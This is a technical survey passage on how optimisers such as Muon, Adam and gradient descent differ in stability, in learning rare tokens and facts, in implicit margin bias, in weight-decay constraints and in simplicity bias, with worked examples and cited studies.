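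Islamov and colleagues trained small fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks with full batches and no momentum. Under steepest descent in the spectral norm, the generalised sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed slightly above it, while the ordinary sharpness on the full CIFAR-10 data remained far below 2/η. Muon's steps have a fixed length, so its generalised sharpness must first be divided by the nuclear norm of the gradient, and this normalised value also stayed near 2/η.

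To check that the limit marks real instability, one spectral-norm run was stopped at four points and continued from each on the quadratic approximation of the loss. Before the run reached the limit, the approximation tracked the real loss, but at the limit it quickly diverged. As in gradient descent, the changing curvature of the real loss seems to keep training stable.

The results for effective and generalised sharpness are compatible. Let M = (GGᵀ)^(1/2) be Muon's implicit metric without momentum. The squared length of a weight change D under M is tr(DᵀMD), which is at most the squared spectral norm of D times the trace of M, and that trace is the nuclear norm of G. Muon's effective sharpness is therefore never lower than its normalised generalised sharpness, and can be much higher. In the 3 × 3 example, the smallest singular value sets the effective sharpness, while the average of all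 three sets the normalised generalised sharpness:

| Singular values, as multiples of η | Effective sharpness × η | Normalised generalised sharpness × η | Change in loss, as a multiple of η² | Cosine between this step and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 0.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 10 | 1.25 | −0.9 | 1/3 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 1.2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −1/3 |

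The loss stops falling when the normalised generalised sharpness reaches 2/η, regardless of the effective sharpness. On this loss, the polar step is also the direction of largest curvature. In a network, the polar step usually isn't in that direction, so the two curvatures can differ.

### Muon in language models

The singular values in the first two rows of the table come from Chen and colleagues, who use them to show that curvature along the current step doesn't determine whether the next step reverses the current one. Gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic shows three signals at ηλ = 2: the loss stops changing, each step exactly undoes the one before, and a slightly higher curvature makes the weight diverge. Chen and colleagues tracked a version of each signal in language models.

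One study trained models of 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion weights using Muon without momentum, with five Newton-Schulz iterations, and AdamW for the remaining weights. The main runs trained the 130-million-weight model on 5.2 billion tokens at four peak learning rates. If minibatch noise leaves only a fraction ρ of the first-order decrease in loss, the expected loss stops falling when the normalised curvature along the step reaches 2ρ/η instead of 2/η.

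In all four runs, the curvature along the step reached its limit of 2ρ/η and stayed near it, so the expected change in loss per step was close to zero, although the validation loss improved over longer periods. The normalised generalised sharpness was much larger and approached 2/η later, while the learning rate was constant. Successive steps were nearly perpendicular, with median cosines between −0.048 and −0.032, whereas an exact reversal would give −1. In the 1-billion-weight runs, on about 40 billion tokens each, the curvature along the step also stayed near its limit and the steps did not reverse. Larger batches made the cosines more negative.

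The finding about the loss is less striking than it looks, because Chen and colleagues prove that the curvature along the step can't remain a fixed distance below 2ρ/η if the loss has a lower bound and the gradients don't shrink too quickly. If it did, fixed-length steps would lower the loss without end. The finding that the generalised sharpness approaches 2/η is better evidence of an edge of stability, but it relies on estimates of a maximum, and Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with independent random seeds.

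In a separate run of the 130-million-weight model with momentum of 0.95, successive steps pointed in similar directions (median cosine 0.712), but the curvature along the step still stayed around 2ρ/η. The reversal signal is therefore not very informative about the momentum version that people use.

Chen and colleagues also changed the learning rate partway through training. Doubling it raised the expected loss at first, but the 130-million-weight model returned almost exactly to balance within 1,000 steps. After the usual decay at the end of training, the runs with the doubled rate had lower validation losses than the others, at both 22 and 130 million weights. Reaching the loss limit therefore doesn't mean that the learning rate is too high.

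### One limit or several

With a fixed metric and a quadratic loss, training converges when η is below 2 divided by the effective sharpness. Above that limit, it diverges from almost every starting point, because almost every error has some component along the unstable direction. For other norms, Islamov and colleagues proved that training converges from every starting point below the limit, but above it they could show divergence only from starting points on a particular line.

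Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, prove that the stronger statement belongs to matrix metrics alone, at least among norms whose unit balls are smooth and strictly curved. For any other such norm, there is a quadratic loss on which a whole region of starting points still converges above the limit. One of their examples uses two weights and the norm

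‖d‖² = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴) + (d₁² + d₂²)/√2.

The Hessian has 5 on the diagonal and −1 off it, all divided by 2√2. The curvature is 3/2 along (1, −1) and 1 along (1, 1), so the limits on η along these lines are 4/3 and 2. At η = 1.5, a step multiplies an error along (1, −1) by −1.25 and an error along (1, 1) by −0.5. Errors near either line also turn toward it, because the step is a nonlinear function of the gradient. The iteration therefore converges from about a third of starting directions and diverges from the rest. Other norms can produce any number of separate limits, with arbitrarily large gaps between them.

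The theorem does not cover the spectral norm, because that norm's unit ball has flat faces. Zaika and Shumaylov treat the spectral norm as the limit of smoother norms and find that, at full-rank gradients, a direction attracts nearby errors only when η already exceeds that direction's own stability limit. This removes the mechanism that creates converging regions in the example. The result fits the rapid divergence that Islamov and colleagues saw on their quadratic approximations, but it applies only to steps that shrink with the gradient, and Muon's steps do not.

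The matrix metric predicts the stability limit well for Adam and RMSProp when v changes slowly. When the preconditioner follows the current gradient, as in sign descent and Muon, the norm is a better predictor. The same test could also show whether an Adam step is better described as steepest descent on an ellipsoid or on a box, and at ordinary values of β₂ the results support the ellipsoid.

### Overshooting near the solution

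Muon is stable only while the curvature is below 2/η times the nuclear norm of the gradient, so this limit falls as the gradient shrinks during training. In the 3 × 3 example, the loss stops falling when the average singular value of the error is η/2.

Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, study the preconditioner's effect on stability in a problem where the optimiser has to recover a matrix from random measurements. Some directions carry the signal, others carry strong but irrelevant variation, and the rest carry weak background variation, a mixture they chose because they found a similar one in the features of trained image models. With infinitely small steps and no momentum, Muon moves towards the answer in straight segments without slowing down, while gradient descent follows a curve and slows as it gets close. With finite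 steps, Muon's constant speed makes it overshoot, and the largest usable learning rate shrinks in proportion to the remaining error.

A small language model trained on Shakespeare's text behaved similarly. With Muon at a constant learning rate, the loss fell quickly for about 500 steps and then stalled at a fairly high value. A decaying learning rate reduced the stall but slowed early progress. Shen and colleagues suggest switching from Muon to AdamW late in training. RMSProp reaches a similar limit at a constant learning rate, but only after the contribution of earlier, larger gradients to v has decayed.

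### Sharpness and generalisation in Muon

Flat solutions might also generalise better, meaning accuracy falls less from training data to new data. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* tests whether sharpness predicts this fall, called the generalisation gap, for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It compares 64 runs each of Muon, Adam and stochastic gradient descent after extensive tuning. Rescaling the weights can change ordinary sharpness without changing the network's predictions, so the paper also uses an adaptive sharpness that corrects for rescaling.

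At a fixed learning rate, runs of the same optimiser with higher adaptive sharpness tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.69. This correlation did not hold across optimisers. Muon's adaptive sharpness averaged 0.82, compared with 1.93 for Adam and 2.06 for stochastic gradient descent, but its gap was not correspondingly smaller.

When the learning rate fell linearly until the end of training, the correlation within each optimiser also disappeared. Muon then had the sharpest solutions (0.71, against 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for stochastic gradient descent) and the highest validation accuracy (94%, against 92% for the other two).

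## Does the preconditioner change what the network learns?

A preconditioner affects which examples a network learns first. When many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, it also affects which set the network ends up with. The best-documented case is in language models, which treat each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as a class. Plain gradient descent learns the rare classes far more slowly than Adam does.

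### Rare words

Gradient descent trains transformers much worse than Adam does, and researchers at first suspected minibatch noise, which is more extreme for text than for images. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested this by enlarging the batch to the whole training set to remove the noise. They used small networks on two image tasks and three language tasks, and tuned the learning rate separately at each batch size. On the language tasks, the gap between gradient descent and Adam grew with the batch size, because Adam made more progress per step while gradient descent made about the same at most batch sizes. Sign descent with momentum did badly with small batches but came close to Adam with the full data set.

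Those models are small by current standards, but the ranking held at a larger scale with ordinary minibatches. On language models with 160 million weights, Orvieto and Gower measured a perplexity of 53.6 for gradient descent with momentum, 37.8 when they also capped the length of the gradient, 33.4 when they instead capped each entry of the momentum, and about 22 for Adam.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, traced much of Adam's advantage over gradient descent to token frequency. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the groups of rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all ten groups.

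Two classes are enough to show the mechanism. Give each class one weight and the loss ½w², and let the classes make up 99% and 1% of the data:

L = ½(0.99w₁² + 0.01w₂²).

This is the earlier problem of one steep and one flat direction, with the class frequencies as the curvatures. If both weights start at 1, gradient descent with η = 1 brings the first almost to zero in one step but needs hundreds of steps for the second. Sign descent moves both weights by η per step regardless of class frequency, so at η = 0.01 both reach zero after 100 steps.

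With only two classes, the slow one contributes 1% of the initial loss, so it hardly matters. Language has many thousands of rare tokens, which together make up a large part of the data. Suppose one token accounts for half of the data and 1,000 others share the rest equally. Gradient descent with η = 2 fits the common token in one step, but after 1,000 steps the weight of every rare token is still 37% as far from the optimum as it was at the start.

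Kunstner and colleagues then created the same problem in image classification, where gradient descent usually keeps up with Adam. They took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added roughly 10,000 classes of five images each, made by stamping a barcode on existing images. Gradient descent learned the original classes but almost nothing about the new ones, which made up half of the data, while Adam learned both. They also trained a ResNet-18 on a subset of ImageNet whose class sizes followed the pattern of word frequencies. Adam outperformed gradient descent on this subset, but not on a uniform subset of similar size. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent.

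Adam's metric can also track curvature. In a softmax classifier, each class k has its own row of weights. Suppose class k makes up a fraction πₖ of the data and the model gives the right answer probability p on its examples. Kunstner and colleagues show that, with many classes, the gradient for that row is roughly proportional to (1 − p)πₖ and the curvature to p(1 − p)πₖ. Both contain the factor πₖ, so dividing by the size of the gradient also corrects for much of the difference in curvature between classes. This correspondence develops during training, because the curvature is the same for every class at the start.

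They also prove a result for a simplified problem in which every class has its own input coordinate and the steps are infinitely small. The loss on class k falls like 1/(πₖt) under gradient descent, where t is time, but exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that doesn't depend on πₖ. They acknowledge that giving each class its own coordinate favours sign descent, and that class imbalance is probably not the only reason for Adam's advantage.

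### Rare facts under Muon

When several classes share the same weights, sign descent no longer treats them equally. Suppose a weight matrix has to store two associations, one along u = (1, 1)/√2 that makes up 99% of the data and one along v = (1, −1)/√2 that makes up the rest. Leaving out the softmax's correction terms, the downhill direction is

0.99uuᵀ + 0.01vvᵀ,

a matrix with rows (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50). Its sign matrix is all ones, which equals 2uuᵀ, so sign descent learns only the common association. Its polar factor is the identity, which equals uuᵀ + vvᵀ, so Muon learns both at the same rate.

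Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, study a one-layer model that stores many facts, some common and some rare. They assume that the vectors representing different facts are perpendicular, and they leave out momentum. Under these conditions, they prove that Muon learns all the facts almost equally well, whatever their frequency. Sign descent does so only for some choices of vectors.

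One test of the prediction used questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whose biographies appeared in the training data far more often than others. All the optimisers did well on people whose biographies appeared often. On those whose biographies were rare, a 160-million-weight model trained with Muon was clearly more accurate than one trained with Adam, and gradient descent did worst.

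In a separate test on web text, Wang and colleagues applied Muon to only some of the layers. The final loss was 3.92 with Adam on every layer and 3.57 with Muon on every layer. Applying Muon only to the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content (value and output), which other work identifies as the places where transformers store facts, gave 3.59. Applying it only to the matrices that determine where to attend (query and key) gave 3.89. These differences are suggestive, but the gap of 0.35 between Adam and Muon is about twenty times the 0.018 that Frans and colleagues measured on a model of similar size after tuning every optimiser, so part of it may come from the optimiser settings.

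### Which classifier each optimiser finds

A model can sometimes fit its training data perfectly in many ways. The simplest case is a linear classifier that labels an input x by the sign of wᵀx, trained on separable data, meaning that some w gives every example its correct label y = ±1. The logistic loss on such data has no minimum, because lengthening a correct w always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow forever during training, and the resulting classifier depends only on their direction.

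The margin of w is the smallest value of y·wᵀx over the training examples, divided by the length of w. Without the division, doubling w would double the margin. Length depends on the norm, so each norm has its own maximum-margin classifier. Once the loss is small, most of it comes from the example with the smallest y·wᵀx, so the loss falls fastest, per unit of added length, in the direction with the largest margin. Steepest descent under a norm therefore tends towards the maximum-margin direction for that norm.

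Suppose a model is trained on a single example with label +1, whose features form a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient always points along this matrix, so each optimiser moves the weights in a straight line from zero. The learned weights are proportional to the matrix itself under gradient descent, the all-ones matrix under sign descent and the identity under exact Muon. All three classify the training example correctly. For a new input with rows (1, −1.5) and (0, 0), these matrices give scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 1, so sign descent classifies it differently from the other two.

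Soudry and colleagues proved the result for gradient descent in 2018. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximises the margin under the max-norm, the largest absolute entry. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extend this to any number of classes and prove the spectral-norm result for exact polar steps without momentum. Their proofs assume separable data, full batches and a decreasing learning rate. For Adam, they also assume that ε is zero and that every entry of the first gradient is nonzero.

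The answer depends on the assumption about ε. With any fixed positive ε, Adam eventually maximises the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does, because the gradients shrink until ε dominates √v and the updates become proportional to the gradient. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, work out how long this takes. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the updates become proportional to the gradient after a number of steps that grows only like (log 1/ε)². At that point the classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin, and the weight vector is already long and grows so slowly that its direction barely changes. Getting close to the maximum Euclidean margin therefore takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, which is very large for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸.

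Muon's standard code also contains a small constant, ε = 10⁻⁷, and divides the momentum B by ‖B‖_F + ε. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that with this constant and a fixed number of Newton-Schulz passes, Muon maximises the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. When the gradient G is much smaller than ε, the normalised matrix is close to G/ε and all its singular values are tiny. Five passes multiply each of them by about 485, so the step is about 485ηG/ε, which is a plain gradient step.

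Removing ε is not enough to make Muon maximize the spectral margin. For a single example with features diag(2, 1), maximizing the spectral margin gives equal weights on the two diagonal entries, while maximizing the Frobenius margin gives a ratio of 2 to 1. With ε = 0, Muon's five passes give a ratio of about 0.62 to 1, which favours the weaker feature, because the polynomial leaves singular values scattered between 0.7 and 1.1. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin with the classical Newton-Schulz polynomial if the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the training step.

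Batch size can also change which margin Adam maximizes. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, using one example per step, maximizes the Euclidean margin instead of the max-norm margin. Signum maximizes the max-norm margin at any batch size.

| Optimiser | Conditions | Norm of the margin it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Small constant learning rate | Euclidean (Frobenius) |
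| Adam | Full batch, ε = 0 | Max-norm |
| Adam | Full batch, fixed ε > 0 | Euclidean, but only after very long training |
| Adam | One example per step | Depends on the data |
| Signum | Any batch size | Max-norm |
| Polar steps | Exact polar factor, full batch | Spectral |
| Muon | Fixed number of passes, full batch, fixed ε > 0 | Frobenius |

These theorems all concern linear classifiers trained until the loss approaches zero. Language models finish training with a loss far above zero and gradients much larger than Muon's ε, so the Frobenius result probably has little bearing on them.

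### Weight decay as a limit on the spectral norm

In practice, people who train with Muon usually add weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. This stops them growing without limit and produces a definite optimisation problem. Write α for the strength of the decay. One step is

W ← (1 − ηα)W − ηUVᵀ = (1 − ηα)W + ηα(−UVᵀ/α).

The new W is a weighted average of the old W and the matrix −UVᵀ/α, which has spectral norm 1/α. If the spectral norm of W starts at or below 1/α, it stays there. If it starts above 1/α, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηα.

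Chen, Li and Liu (2026), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show that Muon with weight decay minimises the loss subject to this limit:

**minimise L(W) subject to ‖W‖ ≤ 1/α,**

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* proves convergence to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a solution of this problem. In a network, such a point need not be the best one. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits Sfyraki and Wang with a related result from 2025. They identified the update as a Frank-Wolfe method, a classical algorithm that keeps the weights within a permitted set by repeatedly averaging them with a point on its edge.

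Weight decay has a different effect under Muon than under plain gradient descent. Let the loss be ½‖W − T‖² in the Frobenius norm, with T = diag(5, 0.5) and weight decay coefficient α = 1. Gradient descent settles at T/2 = diag(2.5, 0.25), which shrinks every direction by the same proportion. Muon with a decreasing learning rate settles at diag(1, 0.5), which reduces the larger singular value to 1/α and leaves the smaller one unchanged. Replacing UVᵀ with the sign matrix limits the largest absolute entry of W to 1/α, instead of the largest singular value.

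A training run may be too short for the weights to reach the limit. A Muon step raises the spectral norm by at most about η, so 10,000 steps at η = 0.001 raise it by roughly 10 at most, while α = 0.01 sets the limit at 100. Weight decay still shrinks the weights in such a run, but the run ends long before the constraint determines the solution. Chen and colleagues also say their theory doesn't yet cover general learning rates or non-smooth losses.

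### Accuracy on new data

Some researchers have blamed preconditioning for solutions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues made the best-known case in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). They constructed a classification problem in which the first feature of each example equals its label, the next two are always 1, and each of the rest occurs in only one example. Positive examples have one of these unique features and negative examples have five.

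Suppose the training set has six positive and four negative examples, and the loss is the squared error. Full-batch AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam converge to weights of magnitude ¼ on every feature that appears in training. The weights on the first three features are positive, and those on the unique features take the sign of their example's label. These weights fit the training data exactly. But a new example's unique features did not appear in training, so only the first three features affect its score. The score is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one, so the classifier labels every new example positive. Gradient descent puts a weight of 0.76 on the first feature and 0.09 on each of the constant ones. New positive examples then score 0.93 and new negative ones −0.58, so the classifier labels them all correctly.

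The example proves that preconditioning can hurt, but not how often it does. Wilson and colleagues also found that adaptive methods did worse on new data in several deep-learning tasks. Later work weakened that evidence. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) reports that when every setting was tuned, including ε, Adam never did worse than gradient descent with momentum, which Adam becomes when ε is very large. Orvieto and Gower recount that Adam became the standard optimiser despite the early concerns, after Loshchilov and Hutter introduced AdamW in 2019. Muon's high validation accuracy in the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier is also evidence against the old claim for vision networks.

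Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, studied regression with more weights than examples, where many solutions fit the data exactly. They found that the natural gradient generalizes better when the labels are noisy or the model can't represent the true relationship, while gradient descent generalizes better when the labels are clean and the true signal lies mostly along the directions in which the data varies most.

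The distinction between fitting and generalising matters less for large language models. Most of their training text is new to them, so a lower training loss usually means a lower loss on other text of the same kind.

### Strong features first, or all at once

Gradient descent tends to learn simple solutions before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. A linear network with two layers shows how it arises. The product of the two weight matrices has to match a target with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. Let θ be the current size of one of these directions in the product and s its target. If the weights start small and aligned with the target, and the inputs are uncorrelated, then up to a constant

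- gradient descent follows dθ/dt = θ(s − θ);
- exact Muon without momentum follows dθ/dt = √θ until θ reaches s.

Suppose the strong direction has a target of 4, the weak one has a target of 1, and both start at 0.001. Under gradient descent, the strong direction is half learned at time 2.1, when the weak one has only reached 0.008. Under Muon, both directions have reached 1 by time 1.9, so the weak one is fully learned. The network therefore passes through a stage with a single direction under gradient descent, but not under Muon.

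Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that skipping this stage can prevent a model from learning structure that tasks share. In one test, a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output had to apply the same simple rule to all 49 pairings, but trained on only 14. With gradient descent, the network learned the shared rule and handled the unseen pairings. With exact Muon without momentum, it fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the others.

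A two-layer transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count round a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When tested on steps of −2, the version trained with gradient descent did nearly as well as on steps of 2, but the version trained with Muon did poorly.

Simplicity bias can also hurt. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that depended on the label. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit for longer than Muon did and classified images without the pixel more accurately. When the pixel was bright, it became the strongest feature, so gradient descent learned it first and Muon did better. All of these experiments use small models and compare Muon mainly with gradient descent, which nobody knows how to use for large language models. They don't show that replacing Adam with Muon makes large models worse in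 any way.

Minibatch noise may also restore part of the bias. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, start from the average sign of a noisy number. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the average sign is about 0.08. If the true gradient is 0.2, the average sign is about 0.16. So when noise dominates, the average step is again proportional to the gradient, and Muon's equation becomes

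dθ/dt = √θ(s − θ),

under which strong directions grow faster. The derivation assumes a linear network and noise that is equally strong in every direction, which minibatch noise isn't.

Jacobs and Burkholz checked whether smaller batches lead to simpler weights in real networks. They measured effective rank, a smoothed count of the directions a weight matrix uses. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks at every learning rate they tried. In a language model with 162 million weights, making the batch four times as large raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182. This increase is consistent with the theory, but too small to suggest that batch size controls much of what a language model learns.

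### Features along individual coordinates

Adam's dependence on coordinates may also affect the trained network's activations. The layers of a transformer pass information through a shared vector called the residual stream. The architecture favours no coordinate of this vector, because rotating the vector and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it leaves the predictions essentially unchanged. Yet in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some coordinates took extreme values much more often than they would if all directions were alike.

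"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" reports that activations in a transformer's residual stream favour particular coordinates. It rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributes the effect to Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate. If that is right, the optimiser influences how easily researchers can interpret a network, since a feature that lies along one coordinate is easier to find than one spread over thousands. Muon's steps rotate with a layer's inputs and outputs, so they don't favour particular coordinates. But a model trained with Muon usually still has an embedding matrix trained with AdamW, and that matrix writes directly into the residual stream.
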